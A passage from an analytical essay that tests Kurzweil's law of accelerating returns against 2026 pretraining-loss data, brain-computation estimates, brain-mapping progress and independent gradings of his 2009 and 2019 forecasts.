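Kurzweil's model allows for rising investment, so the spending doesn't contradict it. But spending will reach its limit sooner than chip design will. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Annual spending of $10 billion, quadrupling every year, would exceed the world's economic output within seven years. Growth in total computing would then have to slow to whatever rate cheaper chips and a growing economy could support.

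### The acceleration in AI models

AI itself may be a better place to look for Kurzweil's acceleration. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released measurements of how well the company's models predict text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that progress in prediction underlies most of what AI systems can do.

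The measure is the model's average surprise at the correct next token, called its loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i in a text of n tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, so the loss L is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, and the evaluation organization METR analyzed the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change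 and at a rate of about 17 percent a year after it.

This is surprising because pretraining normally has diminishing returns. Researchers have found that loss usually follows an equation of the form

L = E + A/C<sup>α</sup>

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and A and α are positive constants. If C grows exponentially, the gap between L and E shrinks by the same percentage each year. The yearly fall in loss therefore gets smaller. For it to become seven times larger, computing power or the efficiency of training must have improved much faster than before.

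Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining had not reached a plateau, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) he called them rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training done after pretraining, including the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

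That pause suggests a less dramatic explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect almost at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about that time as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the steep part of the graph is mostly catching up, and a line through the whole period would better predict the next few years.

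The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact of the method, and that OpenAI concedes its test sample is small. The company also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score without any change in ability. Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of error explains all of the acceleration. Anthropic has also released a curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shows loss falling over time there too, and stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards.

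That omission matters a lot. Lorica noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and its reasoning model o3 scored 149, although the two had about the same pretraining loss.

Measures of what finished models can do show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40 percent faster that October. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on a set of unusual machine learning problems where models had only five attempts and no outside tools.

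These measures also did not speed up again in 2026, whereas the loss data did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. A model that predicts text better would not necessarily use the extra tokens equally well.

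A single increase in speed isn't enough to support the law of accelerating returns, which requires progress to feed back repeatedly into faster progress. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, looked at each company's best models separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which allowed it to catch up. But the speed of progress in the best models overall did not double twice. Two companies adopting the same training method at different times would produce this pattern without any continuing feedback.

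The evidence supports only the narrower claim that AI models are improving faster than they did before 2024. More spending and new training methods explain at least part of the speedup. The case for Kurzweil's law would be much stronger if AI systems began making the discoveries that improve their successors, and if progress sped up repeatedly as a result. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. At the end of 2026, the loss data cover less than a year since the pace changed, which is too short a time to show repeated speedups of this kind.

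### Would cheaper computing transform the economy?

Quiggin objects that computing has changed rapidly while almost everything else has changed slowly, which would be true even if the price of computing had followed Kurzweil's curve exactly. He reposted his review of the 2005 book in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. His copy of the book took six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often traveling more slowly.

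Kurzweil answers that the law covers only information technologies. In the 2010 essay he mocks critics who note that razors went from one blade to two to four and ask where the eight-blade razors are. He says that razors are not "yet" an information technology, but that medicine has become one since researchers sequenced the genome. This makes the law harder to test outside computing, because he can say that any field that progresses slowly hasn't become an information technology yet.

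Quiggin's economic argument concerns the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price is P, people buy an amount proportional to P<sup>−ε</sup>, so their total spending, price times quantity, is proportional to P<sup>1−ε</sup>.

If ε is 1.5 and the price of computing halves, people buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more. Computing then takes a growing share of the economy, and that share improves at computing's speed. If ε is 0.5, they buy 41 percent more but spend 29 percent less, so computing's share shrinks as it improves. *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a 2005 Crooked Timber post, gives an example of how sudden the first outcome can be. Around 1990, progress in the kinds of communication that could be digitized jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent.

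Quiggin says the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, so computing's share has stayed roughly constant. In a November 2026 preface to the same review, reposted as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he asks whether demand for AI will now grow fast enough to pay for the data centers. He says no one can tell for sure, but thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In that case most of the investment would be lost.

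The rise in capital spending doesn't show that elasticity is already above 1, because it measures what companies expect customers to buy, and the objection depends on what customers actually buy. Quiggin also accepts that superintelligent agents would change the answer, because AI would then grow fast enough to take over the economy. His argument doesn't settle whether machines will reach human-level intelligence, but it shows that falling computing prices wouldn't bring about the changes Kurzweil expects unless machines can also do most of the work people do now.

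## How does he get from computing power to human-level intelligence?

Kurzweil estimates how much computing the human brain does and uses that to predict when hardware will be powerful enough. He expects researchers to learn the right software largely from the brain itself. In his 2001 essay on the law of accelerating returns, he called brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", because a fast machine still needs the organization and knowledge that make a brain intelligent.

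### How much computing does a brain do?

The 2001 essay repeats the multiplication from his 1995 talk, of neurons by connections per neuron by calculations per second in each connection:

10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 200 = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second

This estimate assumes that nearly all of the brain's computing happens in its connections and that every connection works at full speed all the time. It leaves out most of the chemistry inside the neuron, which Kurzweil thinks mainly keeps the cell alive. He called the figure conservatively high.

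He later preferred a lower estimate. In a question-and-answer page for his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, he says he arrived at about 10<sup>14</sup> in *The Singularity Is Near*, used a range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> to be cautious, and got 10<sup>14</sup> again in 2012. The lower figure is based on the assumption that a machine only has to match what a group of neurons accomplishes, so engineers can replace the group with a more efficient program. His favorite example was a model of the brain's hearing system by the engineer Lloyd Watts. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that such simulations needed about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons could theoretically perform.

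The $999 graphics card that fell far short of his 2019 hardware forecast did reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. The hardware therefore arrived on time by the lower of these estimates, but the forecast he published in 1999 used the higher one.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made an independent estimate for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) mainly counts the brief electrical spikes that neurons use to communicate. He estimates that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes cross the brain's connections each second. If modeling the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Kurzweil's figures all fall within that range, but Carlsmith assumes that an average neuron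 fires about once a second or less, far below Kurzweil's 200, and allows for more operations per spike.

Carlsmith also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on how many operations it can perform per second. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that. He concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. He describes these as back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field with no consensus.

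The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) argued that Kurzweil's estimate is far too low because the branches that connect neurons also process information. He also said that Kurzweil had relied on the neuroscience of 2005, when the field had about 0.1 percent of its 2015 knowledge. That figure assumes that knowledge doubled every year for a decade, an assumption at least as loose as any of Kurzweil's. Kurzweil also reworked his estimate in 2012. The point about branches is more serious. Carlsmith doubted that extra signaling of this kind would raise his range much, but some of the experts he consulted thought a model should include such details until someone shows that they don't matter.

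AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists further estimates, including one below 10<sup>15</sup> by the engineer Eric Drexler and one of 10<sup>18</sup> from Sandberg and Bostrom's study of brain simulation.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | Every connection makes 200 calculations per second |
| Kurzweil, 2012 | 10<sup>14</sup> | A program only has to match what groups of neurons accomplish |
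| Drexler, 2018 | Under 10<sup>15</sup> | AI programs and brain areas need similar computing for similar tasks |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | Each spike crossing a connection takes 1 to 100 operations to model |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10<sup>18</sup> | The computer simulates a whole network of spiking neurons |

Kurzweil has always answered that errors in these estimates hardly matter, because exponential growth soon makes up for them. In 2000 he said that being wrong by a factor of a billion would throw his forecast off by only a quarter of a century. A factor of a billion is about 30 doublings, so he was assuming one every ten months. At the 16-month pace he reports for recent years, the same error would throw it off by 40 years. The estimates in the table differ by much less, but going from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> would still take about 18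 years at his recent pace, and 33 years at the pace Epoch AI found for graphics processors.

All these figures are for running a mind that has already learned what it knows. Carlsmith points out that training takes far more computing than running. One image-recognition network used about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture and about 10<sup>19</sup> to learn how. A brain performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would perform about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> in its first 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly 30 times as many, and GPT-4 still fell well short of an educated adult in many ways. Matching the brain's speed is therefore not enough for machines that learn less efficiently than people do.

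### Studying the brain for its methods

Kurzweil preferred to get the software from the brain. He called this reverse engineering the brain, which means working out its methods and building them into machines. In the 2001 essay, researchers begin by slicing frozen brains and scanning each thin layer, while scanners for living brains keep improving. He expected that by about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record the connections from close up. Researchers would use the scans to work out each region's methods, and engineers would refine those methods and run them on faster hardware.

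Kurzweil (2000) also described copying a particular person's brain into a computer, perhaps in 2035. That would require an understanding of how neurons interact locally but not of how the brain as a whole produces thought. Human-level AI needs the opposite, the general principles without the individual's memories. (Whether the copy would be conscious is a separate matter, on which Searle and Kurzweil disagree.)

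His best evidence that the plan could work was Watts's model, which covered more than a dozen brain regions. Kurzweil (2001) reported in *One Half of an Argument* that when engineers attached the model to a speech recognition system, it could pick out one speaker against background noise, which ordinary systems of the time could not do. He thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

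Hearing was a favorable case, though, because researchers already knew roughly what its early stages do, such as locating a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. Carlsmith reports that for most circuits deeper in the brain, nobody knows what task they perform, which makes it very hard to judge whether a model of them is right.

An experiment he describes suggests that better scanners would not solve this problem, although Kurzweil's case for reverse engineering relied heavily on brain scanning improving exponentially. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They simulated the chip, so they could record every signal and disable any part. The methods found interesting patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information, even though it is far simpler than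 a brain.

### A hierarchy of pattern recognizers

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the brain consists of hundreds of regions, each organized differently. By 2012 he thought there was much less to discover about how it works. In *How to Create a Mind* he concentrated on the neocortex, which he says makes up 80 percent of the human brain, and argued that all of it works in the same way. He told an interviewer for Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain?* (2013) that the neocortex repeats one module of roughly 100 neurons about 300 million times, and that every module runs the same algorithm.

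Each module recognizes one pattern. In reading, low-level modules detect strokes such as the crossbar of a capital A. Their outputs go to modules that recognize letters, which feed modules that recognize words. Signals also travel downward. If a smudge hides one letter of a familiar word, the word module makes the hidden letter's module more likely to respond. Kurzweil believes that modules much higher up recognize irony or beauty in the same way, and that people build the hierarchy through experience.

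As evidence that the modules are interchangeable, he notes that in people born blind, a region that normally detects edges in images takes on language instead. This shows that one piece of neocortex can learn very different jobs, but not that the job is always pattern recognition or that the neocortex uses the algorithm he proposes.

That algorithm resembles the hierarchical hidden Markov model, a technique he had helped develop for speech recognition. A hidden Markov model treats recorded speech as produced by a sequence of unseen states, such as the sounds the speaker intends, and calculates the most probable sequence. A hierarchical version stacks these models, so that sounds form words and words form phrases. Kurzweil proposed to build a digital neocortex from such models and tune their settings with genetic algorithms, programs that vary, combine and select designs over many generations.

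Marcus objected that the theory was close to existing models, one of them from 1980, and that similar machines had often performed poorly. Kurzweil acknowledged one of the main obstacles on the website for How to Create a Mind. The brain builds its own hierarchy, he wrote, while the connections in most of his models were relatively fixed. A few weeks before the book came out, a neural network with many layers won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It had learned its own hierarchy of features from examples. Kurzweil was right that learned hierarchies were important, but he had backed a different technique for building them.

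### Does the small size of the genome make the brain simple?

Kurzweil's main reason for thinking that researchers could understand the brain in time was the size of the human genome. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes one of four forms, so it can be stored in two bits. The whole genome therefore comes to roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so a computer can compress it a great deal. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil put the useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. In his essay from the same year, he put it at 100 million.

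A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. Naming the target of each of 100 trillion connections among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits per connection, or some 460 trillion bytes in all. Kurzweil concludes that the genome contains rules for growing a brain, with a good deal of randomness in the wiring, and that experience then supplies most of the detail.

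In August 2010 the developmental biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument on his blog Pharyngula, after press reports of a talk in which Kurzweil had reduced the brain's share of the genome to 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. Myers wrote that the genome does not contain the brain's design. It contains instructions for making proteins and for controlling when cells make them, and the brain emerges from billions of cells interacting as they develop. Nobody could work out a brain from the sequence alone, he argued, without first solving how proteins fold and how they and the cells affect one another. (Denton's claim that nobody can understand an organic whole from its parts is related but goes further.)

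Kurzweil replied within days that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He expected researchers to study neurons, connections and brain regions directly. He said he had cited the genome's size, which limits how complex the brain's initial design can be, only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. His earlier writing supports him, since he used the argument in the same way against Lanier in 2001, alongside a plan to scan and model the brain.

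Information theory helps to show what the argument can establish. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. Then

K(newborn brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(everything that reads the genome) + c

where c is a small constant. "Everything that reads the genome" includes the egg cell, the chemistry of proteins and the conditions in the womb. Myers is right that Kurzweil's figure leaves out this term. But the same cellular machinery also builds livers and skin, so it probably contains little design information specific to the brain. The random details of an individual's wiring add information too, but an engineer has no need to copy them. As a limit on the brain's innate design, then, Kurzweil's argument is reasonable, even if the true figure is several times larger than his.

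The genome argument gives very little indication of how long the design will take to find. A short program can produce output so complicated that nobody can work back from it to the program, which is how many ciphers work. Running the genome's instructions on a computer would also mean simulating the chemistry of billions of cells. Myers misread the purpose of the argument, but he was right that the task is difficult, and any forecast of a date depends on how difficult it is.

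Modern AI offers some support for Kurzweil's side. A few thousand lines of code can define and train a large language model, while the finished model takes up hundreds of billions of bytes, nearly all of them learned from data. A compact design can therefore lead to complex abilities. But the people who built these models did not find that design by decoding the brain.

### Lanier on software and Allen on complexity

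Lanier objected that software does not improve the way hardware does. In a 2000 essay he complained that large programs are unwieldy and brittle, that nobody can make them both reliable and easy to change, and that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier.

Kurzweil answered that people who romanticize old software should try using it. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and required a pause between words. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and accepted continuous speech. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. He said his own teams of three or four people did in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years before, which fits a doubling time of six to eight years.

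In that reply, Kurzweil concedes much of Lanier's point. If programmers' productivity doubled every six years from 2001, it would be about 25 times as high by 2029. Hardware that doubled every year, as Kurzweil expected, would improve more than 200 million times over the same period. Programmers working by hand could never have made full use of it, and Kurzweil didn't think they would. His main answer was that AI would rely on methods that organize themselves by learning from examples, so a system could become more complex without anyone writing more rules. He was right about this, and the problems Lanier saw in ordinary programming turned out not to limit AI very much.

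He later added evidence that algorithms can improve faster than chips. According to a report to the US president quoted on How to Create a Mind's website, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Of that speedup, faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But progress there meant solving an exactly stated problem faster, and nobody could state the problem of general intelligence that way.

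Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a broader objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in Technology Review in October 2011. They argued that researchers must understand human cognition scientifically before they can build human-level software, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially. The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more special cases and specialized theories they need to describe it. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They thought it applied especially to the brain, because evolution has refined each of its structures for its own purpose, whereas the transistors in a memory chip are identical.

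Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be that varied, because the genome is too small to specify trillions of unique circuits. He argued that the brain must repeat a limited number of designs many times, as the neocortex and cerebellum do. He also accused Allen of underestimating what a field can achieve because today's problems look hard. He had accused Lanier of the same mistake, which he called "engineer's pessimism".

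They also disagreed about Watson, the IBM program that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Allen called such systems brittle and unable to generalize. Kurzweil answered that Watson had read 200 million pages on almost every subject and could handle puns and metaphors. Allen was closer to the truth about Watson itself, since IBM struggled for years to turn it into a useful medical product, but Kurzweil was closer on the larger trend toward machines that learn by reading.

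Allen and Greaves were largely right that understanding the brain would be slow, but wrong to think that AI would have to wait for that understanding. Others shared that assumption. In October 2014 the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio predicted that getting a machine to describe an image would require another cycle of basic research and take at least two decades. Kurzweil recounts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that the next month Google presented a system that could do it.

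### How much of the brain have researchers mapped?

Brain mapping has advanced quickly, but not nearly as far as Kurzweil's plan required. In 2001 he expected researchers to be able to map all of the human brain's neurons and connections by the third decade of the century. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain. The map covers about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections, and the project also published recordings of activity in tens of thousands of the neurons.

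A map of a brain's connections is not enough to build a working copy. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. Carlsmith reports that as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of what determines how strongly they affect one another and how those effects change.

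The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024 researchers built a simplified model of its whole brain from the wiring diagram, and the model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed, although separately designed controllers computed the leg movements. Both are real steps toward emulation, but only of an insect. Kurzweil's blood-cell-sized scanning robots, predicted for around 2030, do not exist.

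### A different route to the same date

Today's leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of text and other data, and almost nothing in their design comes from brain scans. They are neural networks, a design that draws on an old and very simplified picture of the neuron as a unit that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledges that researchers devised neural networks before they understood in detail how the brain's own networks are organized.

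He had allowed for such a route in 2001, when he told Lanier that reverse engineering the brain was not the only way to human-level AI. His essay from that year describes training large neural networks until they could read on their own, which he expected by the 2010s, and then having them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. This is a remarkably good description of how language models came about, and its timing was only a few years early. But he gave the idea one paragraph, then discussed reverse engineering at length and called it "the most compelling scenario". In 2012 he was still relying on the brain for the algorithms, and he favored hidden Markov models over neural networks.

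In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil shifts his emphasis and presents the history of AI as a contest between two approaches. The symbolic approach gives a machine explicit rules, and he argues that it runs into a "complexity ceiling". With n rules, 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 combinations might go wrong, which is 1,023 for 10 rules and more than 10<sup>30</sup> for 100, so eventually each repair causes more than one new error. Lanier had made a similar point about brittle software. The connectionist approach, which uses neural networks, avoids the ceiling by learning from data. Kurzweil writes that one of its key advantages is that it can solve problems "without understanding them".

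That sentence undercuts the third step of his original argument, in which understanding the brain supplies the software, but it also gives him a stronger argument. If learning can replace understanding, the main thing AI lacked was computing power, and a forecast based on computing power could be right even if its author was wrong about the methods. Kurzweil notes that the price-performance of computing rose about 2.8 billion times between 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that discouraged work on neural networks, and Minsky's death in 2016. In an earlier essay, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil had already blamed the limits of neural networks on computing speed and memory. When Science Friday asked him in 2024 why he had been right when other experts were not, he pointed to his price-performance graph.

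If machines reach human level by 2029, Kurzweil's forecast will have come true, however they got there. It is less clear how far this would support his method. Success would support the claim, which Moravec also made, that abundant computing leads to capable AI, and it would count against skeptics who thought human-level machines would first require a science of the mind. It would not support his account of where the software comes from, and it would only weakly support his hardware curve, since computing became cheaper more slowly than he projected and companies made up much of the difference by spending far more. He would then have been right about the date partly by luck, because two errors offset each other.

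The route also affects what kind of intelligence results. A machine built from an understanding of the brain would probably have roughly human strengths, and its builders would know how it worked. Kurzweil concedes that neural networks, by contrast, tend to be "black boxes" whose makers can't explain their answers. Their abilities are also uneven. According to EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book* (2024), he listed three things still holding AI back from general intelligence: limited memory for earlier parts of a conversation, a weak grasp of how the everyday world works, and poor understanding of social cues such as tone of voice and humor.

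Slow progress in understanding the brain is a bigger problem for his later forecasts than for the one about 2029. Developers can train a language model without knowing how the neocortex works, but connecting the neocortex to computers in the cloud, which Kurzweil expects in the 2030s, would require detailed knowledge of living human brains. In his 2024 book he proposes designing those connections with AI's help, so he may be counting on superhuman AI to supply that knowledge. That would reverse his original plan, in which understanding the brain came first and helped people build AI.

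## How accurate were his forecasts for 2009 and 2019?

Kurzweil says that 86 percent of his forecasts for 2009 were correct or nearly so. When volunteers graded the same forecasts, only 42 percent of their verdicts were favorable, compared with 24 percent for his 2019 forecasts. Both sets of forecasts and his 2029 date come from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so the forecasts are a good check on how well he turns his theory into dates.

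### Kurzweil's own count

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that the book made 108 forecasts for that year. By his count, 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102, or 94 percent. He called three of the others partly correct, said two were about ten years off, and admitted that one was wrong, though he had meant it as a joke.

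By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil was counting 147 forecasts for 2009 in the same book. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, a figure writers still repeat. Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil's AI vision unfolds* cites a claimed accuracy of over 85 percent and praises his precision.

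Kurzweil had a good reason to grade the whole list. One critic had cited three accurate forecasts and five false ones, and selecting examples like this can make any forecaster look bad. But he graded himself generously. He marked as correct a forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence included iPods clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, but a computer in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket.

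John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that most of the forecasts have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". He gave the example of a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and surroundings. This was wrong if taken literally, but if it meant that phones and tablets would take over much of what computers did, it was already coming true when he said it, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

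Rennie also questioned how original the successful forecasts were. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use networked computers for everyday tasks. By 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals on Minitel, a national online service, to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

### Two assessments by volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a more independent score. He first graded ten randomly chosen forecasts for 2009 himself and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited nine volunteers, because many of the grades were a matter of judgment.

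For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the forecasts into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in random order. The volunteers graded each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". A statement counted as true if it held by 2011. Armstrong also asked them to consider whether the statement would have helped someone in 1999 plan ahead, rather than whether it looked impressive in hindsight.

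The volunteers made 531 judgments, of which 27 percent were true, 15 percent weakly true, 11 percent undecided, 14 percent weakly false and 32 percent false. The judgments were therefore split almost evenly between favorable (42 percent) and unfavorable (46 percent). A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, at 30 percent favorable and 57 percent unfavorable, but that exercise did not use the random ordering.

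The sample is small, with about three judgments per statement. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements and so supplied nearly a third of the judgments. But when Armstrong gave each volunteer equal weight, the results changed by only about one percentage point, so her opinions did not determine the score.

The 2019 assessment, which Armstrong ran in 2020, was much larger. He divided the forecasts into 105 statements, and 34 people returned 3,078 judgments, about 29 per statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

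The rules were stricter this time. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required a statement to be true in 2019 itself, without the two extra years allowed for the earlier forecasts, and told assessors to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil lost some points by the COVID-19 rule, because he had forecast that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, and in 2020 they briefly did. But Armstrong's rule was fair, because Kurzweil was describing normal life, not an emergency.

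The results suggest that Rennie's charge of unfalsifiability goes too far. In both assessments the volunteers chose "cannot decide" only about a tenth of the time. They did disagree about the answers, and in 2020 the standard deviation of the grades for a statement averaged 0.97, where 0 would mean that everyone agreed and 2 that half answered "true" and half "false".

Neither assessment can show whether Kurzweil is a skilled forecaster, because neither considered how hard his predictions were to get right. Armstrong told the 2020 assessors that a prediction such as "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A fair test would compare Kurzweil with other people forecasting the same things in 1999. Armstrong strongly suspects that most of them would have done a lot worse, which is plausible, but he had no such forecasts to grade.

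### A score of 7 percent

The software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists in 2022, gave Kurzweil by far the lowest score. Luu graded Wikipedia's bulleted list of Kurzweil's predictions as it stood when Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, cited it in support of the 86 percent figure. The list includes forecasts for 2009 and 2019, but also for 1985, the early 2000s and 2010. Luu left out forecasts too vague to grade, counted near misses as misses, and generally required every part of a forecast to be true. Of the remaining 59, 4 passed, or 7 percent. Adding three debatable successes would make it 7 of 62, or 11 percent.

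The two percentages that people most often set against each other, 86 and 7, therefore describe different lists.

| Who graded, and when | What they graded | What counted as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 forecasts for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 forecasts for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
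| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 forecasts for 1985 to 2019 | True as written | 7% |

### Why the scores differ so much

Late forecasts explain little of the gap between the 86 percent Kurzweil gave himself and the 42 percent Armstrong's volunteers gave him. Counting forecasts as correct if they came true a year or two late raised his own score only from 78 to 86 percent, and the volunteers made a similar allowance.

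Kurzweil expected the top supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. The fastest computer that year managed only about 1.8 quadrillion, so his forecast was about eleven times the actual speed. When a critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", Kurzweil pointed to a machine with the predicted speed that IBM planned to switch on in 2012, three years after his date. His defense is that he gave his dates by decade. He has even argued that if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, his vision will have been essentially correct.

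The number of forecasts also depends on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil counted 108 in January 2010 and 147 in October, and Armstrong counted 172. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives Kurzweil one correct forecast out of two instead of a single wrong one. Dividing the text more finely can also hurt him, because if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, counting them separately could give him four failures instead of one.

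But this can't account for most of the gap either. If all 127 of Kurzweil's successes still counted and the 25 extra statements in Armstrong's version were all false, his score would still be 74 percent.

Most of the difference must come from how the graders interpreted the wording and what they believed about the world. A claim that something "is used" could mean that everyone uses it, that most people do, or that someone somewhere does. Kurzweil tended to choose whichever reading made him right. For example, he had forecast computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. In 2010 he counted a few military and Japanese products as enough to fulfill that forecast, because he had not said that such displays would be "even common".

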